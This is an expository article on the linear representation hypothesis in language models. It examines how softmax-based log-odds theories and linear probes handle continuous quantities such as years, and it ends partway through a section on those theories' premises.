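# Continuous quantities and the binary assumption in log-odds accounts of linear representation in language models

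## Background: next-token scores, log-odds and linear probes

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a language model encodes a concept, such as the sex of a person or the language of a text, as a direction in the vectors it computes. Its roots go back at least to 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vectors for "king" and "queen" differ in nearly the same way as the vectors for "man" and "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers that used the hypothesis's name by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

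One family of theories, log-odds accounts, derives these directions from the last step of a model's computation, where the model turns a vector into probabilities for the next word. The log-odds of two words, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, is a linear function of that vector. These accounts begin with concepts that take two values, like male and female. But researchers have also found directions for years, distances and counts, which take many ordered values and have no natural opposite.

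### From text to token scores

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. In an illustration from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

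Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers, usually between 12 and 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, an earlier draft of the textbook). At every layer, the model has a vector called the hidden state for each token in its input. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward step then transforms each vector separately. Each step adds its result to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so information from low layers can persist to the top. The hidden state mostly represents the current token in the lowest layers and usually represents the next token in the highest.

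After the last layer, the model normalises the final hidden state by shifting and rescaling its entries to a standard mean and spread. The result is the context vector, written λ(x) for a text x. The model also stores an unembedding vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary. Training fixes these vectors, so they are the same for every text. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta used in many of this field's experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and each vector has 4,096 entries.

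The inner product λ(x)·γ(y) is the token's score, or logit. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. In the notation of Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

The divisor is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another. For any two tokens y₁ and y₀,

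log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = λ(x)·γ(y₁) − λ(x)·γ(y₀) = λ(x)·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)).

The log-odds of two tokens are therefore the inner product of the context vector with one fixed vector, the difference between their unembedding vectors.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has only three words, with made-up vectors γ(king) = (3, −0.5), γ(queen) = (3, 0.5) and γ(table) = (0, 0), and the context vector is (1, 2). The scores are then 2 for "king", 4 for "queen" and 0 for "table", and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.117, 0.867 and 0.016. "Queen" is about 7.4 times as likely as "king", and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2. The dot product of the context vector with γ(queen) − γ(king) = (0, 1) is also 2.

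If the context vector moves to (1, 3) and then to (1, 4), the log-odds of "queen" against "king" rise to 3 and then to 4, one unit per step. The probability of "queen" rises from 0.867 to 0.943 and then to 0.976, so the second increase is smaller than the first. Under softmax, the log-odds are a linear function of the context vector, but the probabilities are not.

Log-odds determine the ratio of two tokens' probabilities but not their sum. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about steering, which is changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal vectors. Adding a vector can shift the balance between a verb and its third-person form as intended, but also shift probability to unrelated tokens such as "to".

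The formula also does not completely determine the geometry. Park and colleagues show that multiplying all unembedding vectors by any invertible matrix, and all context vectors by the inverse transpose of that matrix, leaves every probability unchanged. Lengths and angles among the vectors are therefore partly an accident of training. But an invertible linear map keeps straight lines straight and equal steps along a line equal. So it makes sense to ask whether a model puts successive years on a line, even though the angle between that line and another may mean little.

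### Two kinds of linear probe

The log-odds formula concerns the model's output. To find out what the model represents in earlier layers, researchers use linear probes. They run many texts through the model, save the hidden states at one layer, and fit a linear formula that predicts a known label from each hidden state h.

When the label is a yes or a no, the formula is logistic regression. The probe gives the probability that a concept W has the value 1:

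P(W = 1 | h) = σ(β·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here β is a vector of weights and b is a single number, and the fitting procedure chooses both. The log-odds of W = 1 are β·h + b, so a logistic probe's log-odds are linear in the vector it reads, as softmax's are. If the next token must be either "king" or "queen", softmax gives "queen" the probability σ(λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))). This is a logistic probe on the context vector, with β equal to the difference of the two unembedding vectors and b equal to zero. In the example above, that probability is σ(2), or about 0.88. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) presents the link between word-pair directions and logistic probes as a direct consequence of softmax.

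A probe fitted to data can still differ from the direction that the word pairs define. Park and colleagues note that a probe for French could also pick up maleness if the French texts in its data set were mostly about men. The difference between "king" and "queen" is not affected by this correlation.

When the label is a number, the formula is ordinary linear regression. The probe predicts

ŷ = w·h + b

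and the fitting procedure picks w and b to make the squared errors small, usually with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression). Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted probes of this kind to predict coordinates and dates from the hidden states of names. No σ appears in the formula and no probability comes out of it. If such a probe works perfectly, one more year always raises w·h by the same amount.

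The usual measure of success is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the probe predicts:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the mean of the true values. Take three songs from 1960, 1980 and 2000, and a probe that predicts 1965, 1980 and 1995. The squared errors add up to 50, the squared distances from the mean to 800, and R² is about 0.94. A probe that answered 1980 for every song would score 0. One that got the order backwards, with 2000, 1980 and 1960, would score −3. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, reads the scale the same way: one for perfect prediction, zero for doing no better than the mean, negative for doing worse.

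The probes of Gurnee and Tegmark have between 4,096 and 8,192 weights per predicted number, which is enough to memorise a good deal, so researchers score probes on held-out examples and run controls. *Control tasks*, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes, assign random labels to words. If a probe learns these as well as the real labels, its score is evidence only of its own capacity. Another control is to give probes the hidden state of the wrong token. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026), probes recovered a difference between numbers with an R² near 1 from the hidden state of the 27th token, while probes given the 57th token scored below zero.

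Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present in a form a linear formula can read, not that the model uses it. For example, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, fitted both kinds of probe to open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The regression probes predicted the logarithm of a number's size, and the logistic probes predicted which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation and the other was not. The logistic probes were right more than 90% of the time, but the models were right only 50 to 70% of the time when asked the same question in words, where guessing would give 50%. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers have to intervene, for instance by removing the direction a probe has found or by steering along it, and then check whether the output changes as predicted.

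Researchers also often use two other tools, neither of which needs labels. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of hidden states varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. Keeping only the first few directions lets researchers plot the states in two or three dimensions, or fit a probe with far fewer weights.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each hidden state as a weighted sum of only a few of them. Researchers treat these directions as candidate features of the model. For example, *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to extract a representation of the years of the twentieth century.

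### Quantities without an opposite

The softmax identity holds for any pair of words, including "king" and "queen" or "king" and "cabbage". The substantive claim in the log-odds account is that many word pairs that differ in the same concept also differ along the same direction. Where this is true, the shared direction works as a logistic probe for the concept, which explains why logistic probes succeed on two-valued concepts at the output.

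Regression probes do not obviously fit this explanation, although the literature often treats the two together. Park and colleagues list several meanings of "linear representation". One is measurement, where a linear probe can read off the value of a concept, and they cite Gurnee and Tegmark's study of places and dates as an example. They then restrict their formal treatment, including their theorems, to binary concepts "for simplicity of exposition". Gurnee and Tegmark had pointed out that earlier evidence for linear features was almost always about binary or categorical ones. The 2026 paper on the geometry of softmax has a more refined treatment of probes and steering, but it also works with two-valued contrasts.

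Extending the theory beyond binary concepts may take more than extra notation. "King" can be paired with "queen", which differs from it in sex and little else, but the year 1969 has no single counterpart of this kind. Years are ordered, so 1969 can be contrasted with 1970, 1869 or any other year, and the theory would have to specify which contrast defines the direction. A number may also lack an unembedding vector of its own. Park and colleagues had to leave out "princess" because Llama 2 splits it into "prin" and "cess", and a model that splits numbers into digits likewise has no single vector for 1969.

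The two kinds of probe also predict different things. One predicts the log-odds between two possible next tokens, while a regression probe can recover a property of a song, such as its release year, from the hidden state at the end of the title, where the next token need not be a year. Softmax constrains next-token probabilities, but it is not clear that it constrains anything else.

The theorems concern the context vector, just before the output, and Lee and colleagues stress that they guarantee nothing about earlier layers. Yet probing and steering often work best in the middle layers, and the survey finds no settled explanation for this. A good regression probe therefore falls outside the log-odds account both because its target is continuous and because it reads from a middle layer.

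Modell writes that continuous concepts "don't fit in to the binary framework" and points to growing evidence that models represent them on curves and surfaces that bend through several dimensions. A linear probe may succeed on such a curve, so a high R² alone doesn't establish that the representation is straight. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that numbers lie on a curved structure in the language model Qwen, but that the model compares them using linear representations.

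How much of the log-odds account still applies when a concept has a continuum of values instead of two? Do language models represent such quantities along straight lines, along curves, in overlapping pieces, or along lines that hold only within a bounded range?

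## What it can mean for a quantity to be represented linearly

Veitch counts at least three things that researchers have studied as "linear representation". For a quantity such as a year, there are at least five, and a model can satisfy some without the others. Here, x is the value and h is the hidden state.

- Linear readout: a linear regression recovers the value, so that w·h + b equals x or comes close to it.
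- Straight-line code: the hidden states lie on a straight line, evenly spaced. If nothing else about the text changes, h = c + xv for a fixed point c and a fixed vector v.
- Additive steering: adding a fixed vector to h raises the value that the model acts on by a fixed amount, whatever the value was before.
- Ordering: some direction w merely ranks the values. When x goes up, w·h goes up, but by no particular amount.
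- Small subspace: the part of h that changes with x stays within a few dimensions, inside which it may bend.

A straight-line code for x requires even spacing. If the states lie on a line but crowd together as x grows, they may form a straight-line code for the logarithm of x, but not for x itself.

### Which claims imply which

Suppose that only x varies from text to text and that each claim holds exactly. Then a straight-line code implies linear readout, ordering and a small subspace, and linear readout implies ordering. Nothing else follows. Six toy codes are enough to show this:

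- Parabola: h = (x, x²). The first coordinate is the value, but the states bend.
- Uneven spacing: the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 sit at positions 1, 10, 100 and 1000 on one axis. The order is perfect, but the best linear regression has an R² of only 0.68.
- Full circle: the states fit in a plane, but no direction ranks them all correctly.
- Many waves: h = (x, cos x, cos 2x, …, cos 1000x). The first coordinate is the value, but the states spread over about a thousand dimensions.
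- Unused line: h = c + xv, but the later layers ignore the direction v.
- Circle with a dial: h = (0, cos x, sin x), and the later layers compute the angle of the last two coordinates and add the first. Adding (1, 0, 0) always raises the result by 1, but the states lie on a circle.

| If this holds | This follows | This does not follow (counterexample) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line code | Linear readout, ordering, small subspace | Additive steering (unused line) |
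| Linear readout | Ordering | Straight-line code (parabola); small subspace (many waves); additive steering (unused line) |
| Additive steering | Nothing | Linear readout, ordering, straight-line code (circle with a dial); small subspace (many waves, if later layers read only the first coordinate) |
| Ordering | Nothing | Linear readout (uneven spacing); straight-line code (parabola); small subspace (many waves); additive steering (unused line) |
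| Small subspace | Nothing | Linear readout, ordering, straight-line code (full circle); additive steering (unused line) |

Additive steering differs from the other four claims because it concerns what later layers do with the hidden state, while the others concern only where the hidden state lies. Lee and colleagues call the first the use of a representation and the second its formation, and they want anyone who makes a claim about linearity to specify which one they mean.

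In real texts other things vary too, so a straight-line code does not guarantee a linear readout. Suppose three quantities share a plane, with directions 120° apart. To read the first and ignore the others, w would have to be perpendicular to both of the other directions, but the only such vector in the plane is zero. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give general bounds on the number of dimensions needed. If a model stores m features and at most k are active in any text, about k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough for a nonlinear decoder, while a linear decoder needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k).

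The vector used to read a quantity also need not be the vector that changes it. Suppose h = x·(1, 1) + z·(0, 1), where z is some other quantity. Adding (1, 1) to h raises x by 1 and leaves z alone, but a linear probe for x has weights (1, 0). Adding those weights to h raises x by 1 and also lowers z by 1. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) attribute the confusion to the fact that both vectors are stored as lists of d numbers, even though a change of coordinates affects them differently, just as it does context vectors and unembedding vectors.

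### Curved codes, piecewise codes and bounded ranges

In a curved code, the hidden states for successive values lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Modell writes the curve as u₁f₁(x) + … + u_d f_d(x), with fixed vectors u and functions f. A linear readout of the hidden state can produce only weighted sums of these functions, plus a constant. From a straight line it can produce only ax + b, but from the parabola it can produce any quadratic in x. A bend therefore gives the next layer more functions to use, which is one possible reason training might produce curves. Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026) note that theorists had related such shapes to classification but had no general theory for regression, and they develop one in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*.

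In a piecewise code, each feature or direction covers one stretch of the range. One direction might be active for years around 1950 and fade out by 1960 while a second takes over. As the year advances, the hidden state turns from the first direction towards the second, so a piecewise code with overlapping pieces also traces a curve. The piecewise and curve descriptions can fit the same points, but they differ on whether the pieces function as units in the model.

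A bounded range is the interval of values over which a linear readout or a direction works. Any of these shapes can have one, including a straight line whose states stop changing beyond some value.

### A high R² on an arc

Spread the values from −1 to 1 evenly along a half circle, so that h(x) = (cos(πx/2), sin(πx/2)), and regress x on the two coordinates. The first coordinate is the same for x and −x, so it does not help, and the best prediction is a multiple of s = sin(πx/2). Writing E for the average over all values,

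R² = (E[x·s])² / (E[x²]·E[s²]).

The averages of x² and s² are 1/3 and 1/2. Integration by parts gives the remaining one:

E[x·s] = ∫₀¹ x·sin(πx/2) dx = [−(2/π)·x·cos(πx/2)]₀¹ + (2/π)·∫₀¹ cos(πx/2) dx = 0 + (2/π)² = 4/π² ≈ 0.405.

So R² = (4/π²)² · 6 = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986. If the values are the years from 1900 to 2000, the typical error is about 3.5 years. A little noise in real hidden states would make it hard to detect the difference between 0.986 and 1, so we cannot use a high R² to distinguish a line from an arc.

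The same calculation works for longer arcs. The table also gives the reverse R², the share of the hidden states' variance that a linear function of x predicts. The reverse R² is 1 for a noiseless straight-line code.

| Arc | R² | Reverse R² | Values that the probe's direction ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half circle | 0.986 | 0.83 | All |
| Three quarters | 0.90 | 0.60 | The middle two thirds |
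| Full circle | 0.61 | 0.30 | The middle half |

On three quarters of a circle, the probe reaches an R² of 0.90, even though its predictions fall as the quantity rises at both ends of the range. So unless the readout is exact, a high R² does not even show that the predictions preserve the order of the values.

Different spacing can remove the error. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* describes an arc on which one coordinate is proportional to the value and another keeps the length constant, for example h = (√(1 − x²), x). This is again a half circle, and R² is exactly 1.

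A high R² can come even from an untrained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed pairs of numbers through networks with random weights. Once the networks were about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the numbers with an R² near 1. The reverse R² levelled off at about 0.2, compared with 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights to output the numbers. In DINOv3, a trained vision model, probes recovered the positions of drawn people and animals with an average R² of 0.88, but the reverse R² was 0.18. The study did not include language models.

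However, a low reverse R² doesn't prove that the representation is curved. A song's hidden state also encodes its artist and genre, so the release year would account for little of the variance even if the years lay on a perfectly straight line. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore compare the reverse R² with the highest value that any set of the same number of factors could reach.

### Tests that separate lines from curves

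Several other tests can tell the shapes apart. The figures below are for the years from 1900 to 2000 on the half circle.

- Extrapolation: fit the probe on one range and apply it beyond. A straight line that continues causes no trouble. If the arc continued past 2000, the probe would give 2025 the same estimate as 1975.
- Agreement between probes: fit one probe to 1900–1925 and another to 1975–2000. On a line their directions agree. On the half circle they point 135° apart, and the early probe ranks the late years in reverse.
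- Distances: compare the length of the path through successive values with the straight-line distance between its ends. On a line the two are equal, but on the half circle the path is 1.57 times as long. With real data, researchers approximate the path by linking each state to its nearest neighbours, and noise can create false short cuts.
- Residuals: plot the true value minus the prediction against the true value. Between about 1913 and 1987, the predictions lie too far from 1950, by up to 4 years. Outside that interval they lie too close to it, by up to 9.5 years. Noise alone can tilt this plot, because it makes a regression pull its predictions towards the mean, so the sign of a curve is a bend in the plot and not a slope.
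- Nonlinear probes: give the probe the squares and products of the coordinates as well. R² rises from 0.986 to 0.9997. On a straight-line code there is nothing to gain.
- Control labels: fit the nonlinear probe to shuffled values too, as in a control task. Its advantage counts only if it disappears there.
- Interventions: add the same vector to states with different values. If the model uses a straight-line code, each value rises equally. On the half circle, the vector that moves 1950 towards 1960 pushes 2000 off the curve at a right angle.

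Another option is Modell's Manifold Probe, which transforms the target instead of the probe. An ordinary regression predicts x, whereas the Manifold Probe searches for the function of x that a linear formula predicts best, then for the next best function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A straight-line code yields one function, but the half circle yields two, the sine and the cosine. The test also detects the unevenly spaced arc, whose R² of 1 leaves no residuals to plot.

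These tests are not equally robust. Stretching or squashing the space can flatten the half circle until its path is barely longer than the distance between its ends. This changes distances, angles and the reverse R², but the R² of a regression without a penalty stays at 0.986, and the pattern of residuals and the failure beyond 2000 also remain. The extrapolation test has a different weakness, because a straight line with a bounded range fails it too.

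An easy check can indicate in advance how reliably an intervention will work, at least for two-valued behaviours. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 data sets of these behaviours in the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Steering vectors worked more reliably when the individual differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. For a quantity, the corresponding check would compare the step from 1900 to 1910 with the step from 1990 to 2000. On the half circle, these steps point in nearly opposite directions.

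### A subspace for each feature and a value within it

If a model can represent a quantity along a curve, the linear representation hypothesis needs an exception or an amendment. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) splits the older hypothesis into two claims, that every feature lies along a one-dimensional line and that a hidden state is a sum of a few such features. It keeps the second claim but replaces the first, allowing each feature to occupy a low-dimensional subspace nearly perpendicular to the subspaces of other features.

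They require a feature to be irreducible, so that an arbitrary bundle of features doesn't count as a single feature. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as dog breeds. A circle of weekdays is irreducible because no rotation separates its coordinates in either way, and a half circle of years would be irreducible for the same reason.

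*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* restates this as the multidimensional linear representation hypothesis. The hidden state for a text t is

h(t) = Σ ρ_f(t)·v_f(t),

where the sum runs over the features f present in the text. The number ρ_f is positive and gives the strength of the feature, and v_f is a vector of length 1 in the feature's subspace that gives its value. For the feature "year", ρ would be how strongly the text evokes a year and v would be which year. If v_f never changes, this is the older hypothesis. The paper adds the assumption that values and directions correspond one to one and continuously, so that an interval of values becomes a curve and a cycle becomes a loop.

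The interpretability researcher Chris Olah argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that such a model is still linear in the sense that matters. He concedes that his group's earlier definition conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the second claim much deeper. It requires that features combine by addition and that a feature that is present more strongly has a longer vector in the same direction. A curve of years can satisfy both conditions. Each year then has its own ray from the origin, and probing or steering for a particular year still involves one direction. If features did not combine by addition, researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights.

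Olah's conditions restrict the shape that a quantity's representation can take. Since length represents strength, a change in value has to change the angle. States of equal strength then lie on a sphere, which contains no straight segments, so a year that the model encodes this way has to follow a curve, even if only a slight one. A quantity that is itself a strength, such as how positive a review is, can still follow a straight line. Olah was "not at all confident" that his definitions would last, and considered a third condition, that a linear function can recover a feature's strength up to some noise.

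Engels and colleagues accept this account. They call the circles they found linear because they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, but also nonlinear because that subspace has more than one dimension.

### Whether the amended hypothesis predicts less

A hypothesis that allows any curve predicts very little. For example, the average hidden states for 70 different years will lie on some curve in a subspace of at most 69 dimensions, however the model represents them, and a hidden state typically has thousands of dimensions. The straight-line code, by contrast, makes a definite prediction for every test listed above.

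Lee and colleagues see a similar problem in the wider literature. The strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, is falsifiable, and they count the circular representation of weekdays among the evidence against it. No counterexample can refute the weak version, that some features are directions, because its defenders can reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose that each claim should specify the model, layer, feature, data set and tolerated error in advance.

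Fixing the feature before probing matters a great deal, because a researcher who picks it afterwards can nearly always find one that a linear probe predicts well. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces were right only 62 to 75% of the time, but probes for "my" and "your" pieces reached 99%. If a model represents weekdays on a circle, a linear probe does badly at predicting a number from 1 to 7 but can succeed at predicting a sine and a cosine.

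However, they count a representation as formed when a linear formula predicts the feature within the tolerated error, which is the linear readout claim. The half circle of years meets this criterion unless the tolerance is below 1.4% of the variance, so the proposal makes claims falsifiable but does not distinguish lines from arcs.

Engels and colleagues reply to the objection by describing their version as stricter than the original hypothesis. Any curve is a sum of one-dimensional features, one for each dimension it occupies. The original never specified how independent those features had to be, so it already allowed curves, and the new version adds a requirement of irreducibility. This reply is fair on the loosest reading of the original, but it doesn't help on the reading that gives each quantity one direction, since that reading rules out all curves.

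A strict version of linear representation can still be useful because it makes testable predictions possible. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every representation is a sum of a few fixed directions with non-negative strengths. They derive that many features in a small sparse autoencoder should reappear in all larger ones. In their tests on text-embedding models, about 70% of the features from autoencoders of size 4,000 had matches in every larger size up to 131,072. If a quantity were instead represented along a continuous curve, a larger autoencoder could cover the curve with finer pieces and drop the old ones. The two hypotheses can therefore lead to different predictions for quantities, and the unmatched 30% is compatible with both.

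A false claim can be made true by weakening it, so Yao and colleagues compare such claims by strength, which they measure by how large a group of transformations leaves the claim true. "The years lie on a line" and "the years lie in a plane" remain true under every invertible linear map. "The weekdays lie on a circle" remains true only under rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling, because other maps turn the circle into an ellipse. Softmax leaves the choice of linear map open for the context vector, so the roundness of a circle there may be an accident of training, but the fact that the points form a loop is not.

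The amended hypothesis makes more specific predictions once researchers choose a shape in advance. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* derives two, that values should appear in the right order along the curve and that distances along it should match distances between values. The second is easy to adjust after seeing the results. When equal distances between years did not fit GPT-2, the paper adopted a logarithmic scale that did. A prediction about unseen values would be harder to adjust afterwards. For example, researchers could fit a smooth curve in three dimensions to the hidden states of the even years and check whether it also passes through those of the odd years. A set of 70 arbitrary points would almost certainly fail this test.

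## Where the log-odds theorems assume two values

Under the amended hypothesis, researchers have to choose a shape in advance. The log-odds account derives a shape, one direction per concept, from how softmax works. It relies mainly on two theories, both about concepts with two values. Park and colleagues prove what follows if many word pairs share a direction. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, try to explain why the pairs share one.

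### Word pairs with a shared direction

Park and colleagues define a concept as a hidden variable W that the context influences and that in turn influences the next token. W is 0 or 1, and they assume that its value can be determined from the token. For the concept male⇒female, for example, "king" implies W = 0. The concept then amounts to a collection of counterfactual pairs (Y(0), Y(1)), such as ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen"), whose members differ only in W.

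The concept has an unembedding representation γ_W if, for every pair,

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α·γ_W, with α > 0.

The differences must all be positive multiples of a single vector, though the multiple α may vary from pair to pair. The paper calls the set of such multiples a cone.

The measurement theorem then takes two steps. Suppose the next token is one of the two words in a pair. Their log-odds are

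log [P(Y(1) | λ) / P(Y(0) | λ)] = λ·(γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0))) = α·λ·γ_W.

The first equality is the softmax identity and the second is the definition. So γ_W works as a logistic probe for every pair, up to the scale α.

The definition assumes a shared direction, so whether one exists has to be tested. Park and colleagues checked 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B, with between 4 and 63 word pairs each. They left out one pair at a time and compared its difference with the average difference of the others. For 26 concepts, the differences lined up much better than those of random word pairs. The exception was thing⇒part, as in "bus" and "seats".

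Steering needs a vector that lives among the context vectors instead. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if their values can vary freely, so that every combination has a word. Sex and English-or-French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. Now take two contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", that differ in how likely they make W = 1 but not in the odds of any separable concept. If the differences between all such pairs of context vectors point the same way, that direction is the embedding representation λ_W. It satisfies

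λ_W·γ_W > 0, and λ_W·γ_Z = 0 for every separable concept Z.

The intervention theorem follows directly. Adding c·λ_W to the context vector changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by c·α·λ_W·γ_W, which grows in proportion to c, while the log-odds of "roi" against "king" do not change. The theorem covers only the odds within such pairs, so it does not determine which token becomes most likely overall. When Park and colleagues steered the context towards female, the most likely next token became "queen" after "Long live the" but "woman" after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a".

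### What changes with a third value

Park and colleagues "restrict attention to binary concepts" to keep the exposition simple. The algebra of the measurement theorem does not need this restriction. If a concept has K values, each pair of words becomes a family of K words, Y(0) to Y(K−1). Softmax then gives K−1 log-odds against Y(0), each linear in the context vector. The logistic probe becomes multinomial, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

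The conclusion that a concept is one direction does not extend to families of more than two words. A pair of words has only one difference, so it can define only one direction, but a family of K words has K−1 differences from its first member, and softmax allows them all to point in different directions.

The list of 27 concepts already splits some variables with more than two values into pairs. An English verb has forms such as "accept", "accepts", "accepting" and "accepted", and the list has a separate concept for each of the six pairs of forms. Three vectors are enough to generate all six, because some steps are differences of others. For example, the step from "accepts" to "accepted" is the step from "accept" to "accepted" minus the step from "accept" to "accepts". Adjectives have three degrees, and the list has one concept for "bad" and "worse" and another for "bad" and "worst". The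 theory does not require the directions for these two concepts to agree.

Suppose the definition gives every pair of values its own direction, shared by all word families. With three values, if the step from 0 to 1 and the step from 1 to 2 point in different directions, each family forms a triangle, which needs two dimensions, and the triangles all have the same angles and differ only in size. If the steps point in the same direction, each family lies on a line, but the ratio between the steps can vary from family to family. Neither case guarantees a straight-line code with consistent spacing.

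Steering raises a further problem, because the intervention theorem rules out side effects only on concepts that are causally separable from the one being steered. Park and colleagues point out that English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not causally separable, since no word can be both French and Russian. The theorem therefore puts no limit on how a vector that raises French against English affects Russian. The same is true of any two contrasts within one many-valued concept, such as 1969⇒1970 and 1969⇒1971.

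The argument can be extended to a concept with K values if its K−1 contrasts are linearly independent. For each contrast, there is then a steering vector whose inner product is 1 with that contrast and 0 with the others, and which does not change separable concepts. But the concept now has a (K−1)-dimensional space of steering vectors. The binary restriction simplifies the proofs, but it also excludes every case in which one direction might not be enough.

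### Why the word pairs might agree

Jiang and colleagues try to derive the shared direction that the definitions above assume. In their model, a token stands for a list of m yes-or-no concepts, c ∈ {0,1}^m. A context fixes some of the concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not sex. The probability of the next token is the probability of the open concepts given the fixed ones.

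Different lists always map to different tokens (the map is injective), so each token determines the value of every concept. The main theorems also assume that every list occurs. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens could then represent at most 14 concepts, because 15 would need 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tokens. Jiang and colleagues report that linear structure still appeared in simulations where many lists were missing.

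Their first theorem starts from matched log-odds. Fix a concept i and consider the contexts that leave it open. Assume that in each of them, whatever the other concepts are, the model gives the two tokens that differ only in i the log-odds

log [p(C_i = 1) / p(C_i = 0)].

Independent concepts are meant to satisfy this. Let Δ_c be the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two tokens. By the softmax identity, its inner product with each of these context vectors equals the same constant, whatever c is. A vector's inner products with a set of vectors determine its component in their span. All the Δ_c therefore have the same component in the span of these context vectors and are parallel there.

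This result is more limited than it seems. The theorem excludes every context that determines the concept's value, because the log-odds there would involve the logarithm of zero. And if the two values are equally common, the constant is zero, and so is the shared component.

It is easier to see what the component encodes when a concept has more than two values. Suppose an independent concept has three values with overall probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The same proof works, and within this span it places the values on a line at 0, ln(0.2/0.7) ≈ −1.25 and ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ −1.95. The directions are parallel, but each value's position is set by its log frequency. If the values were years, the line would order them from most to least frequently mentioned.

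The number of dimensions also depends on whether the concept is independent of others. In a more general version of the theorem, where a concept depends directly on n others, the differences can occupy as many as 2ⁿ dimensions. Even for a two-valued concept, they could occupy eight dimensions if it depended directly on three others.

Jiang and colleagues themselves consider matched log-odds too strict for language, so they add a second argument, about training. Take one context that fixes concept i at 1 and another that fixes it at 0, with context vectors f₁ and f₀. In each context, the model should give almost no probability to a token with the wrong value. Every difference Δ_c should therefore have a large positive inner product with f₁ and a large negative one with f₀. The loss is

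L = Σ_c [exp(−Δ_c·f₁) + exp(Δ_c·f₀)].

This is a binary classification task within next-token prediction, with the difference Δ_c as the classifier and the two context vectors as its data. In 2018, Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on such a loss turns the classifier towards the max-margin solution, the direction that keeps the nearest data point as far from the boundary as possible. Every Δ_c has the same two data points, so all of them converge to the same direction. If training also adjusts the context vectors, f₁ − f₀ converges to that direction too, provided that the vectors start perpendicular and equally long.

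The simulations support this argument better than the one about matched log-odds. Jiang and colleagues generated concepts with random dependencies, so matched log-odds would not generally hold. With three to seven concepts, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was still 0.97 or higher, where 1 means two vectors point the same way. In Llama 2, the difference between French and Spanish sentences aligned better with the direction from French–Spanish word pairs than with most unrelated directions, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

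This second proof depends on there being only two values. With K values there are K context vectors, and in each context the right token must be more probable than K−1 others. Every word family still has the same contexts, so the families should still have similar arrangements, but with K corners instead of two ends.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) traces theory about the shape of such arrangements to neural collapse, the finding that the final layer of a classification network moves its categories towards the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or their equivalent in more dimensions). Later work found a similar structure for next-token prediction. All corners of a regular simplex are equally far apart, so 1969 would be no closer to 1970 than to 1869. In language, unlike in classification, one context can allow several next tokens,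 which may let related values sit closer together.

### The other premises

The proofs also depend on a value that the token reveals, on other concepts that vary freely, and on the last layer.

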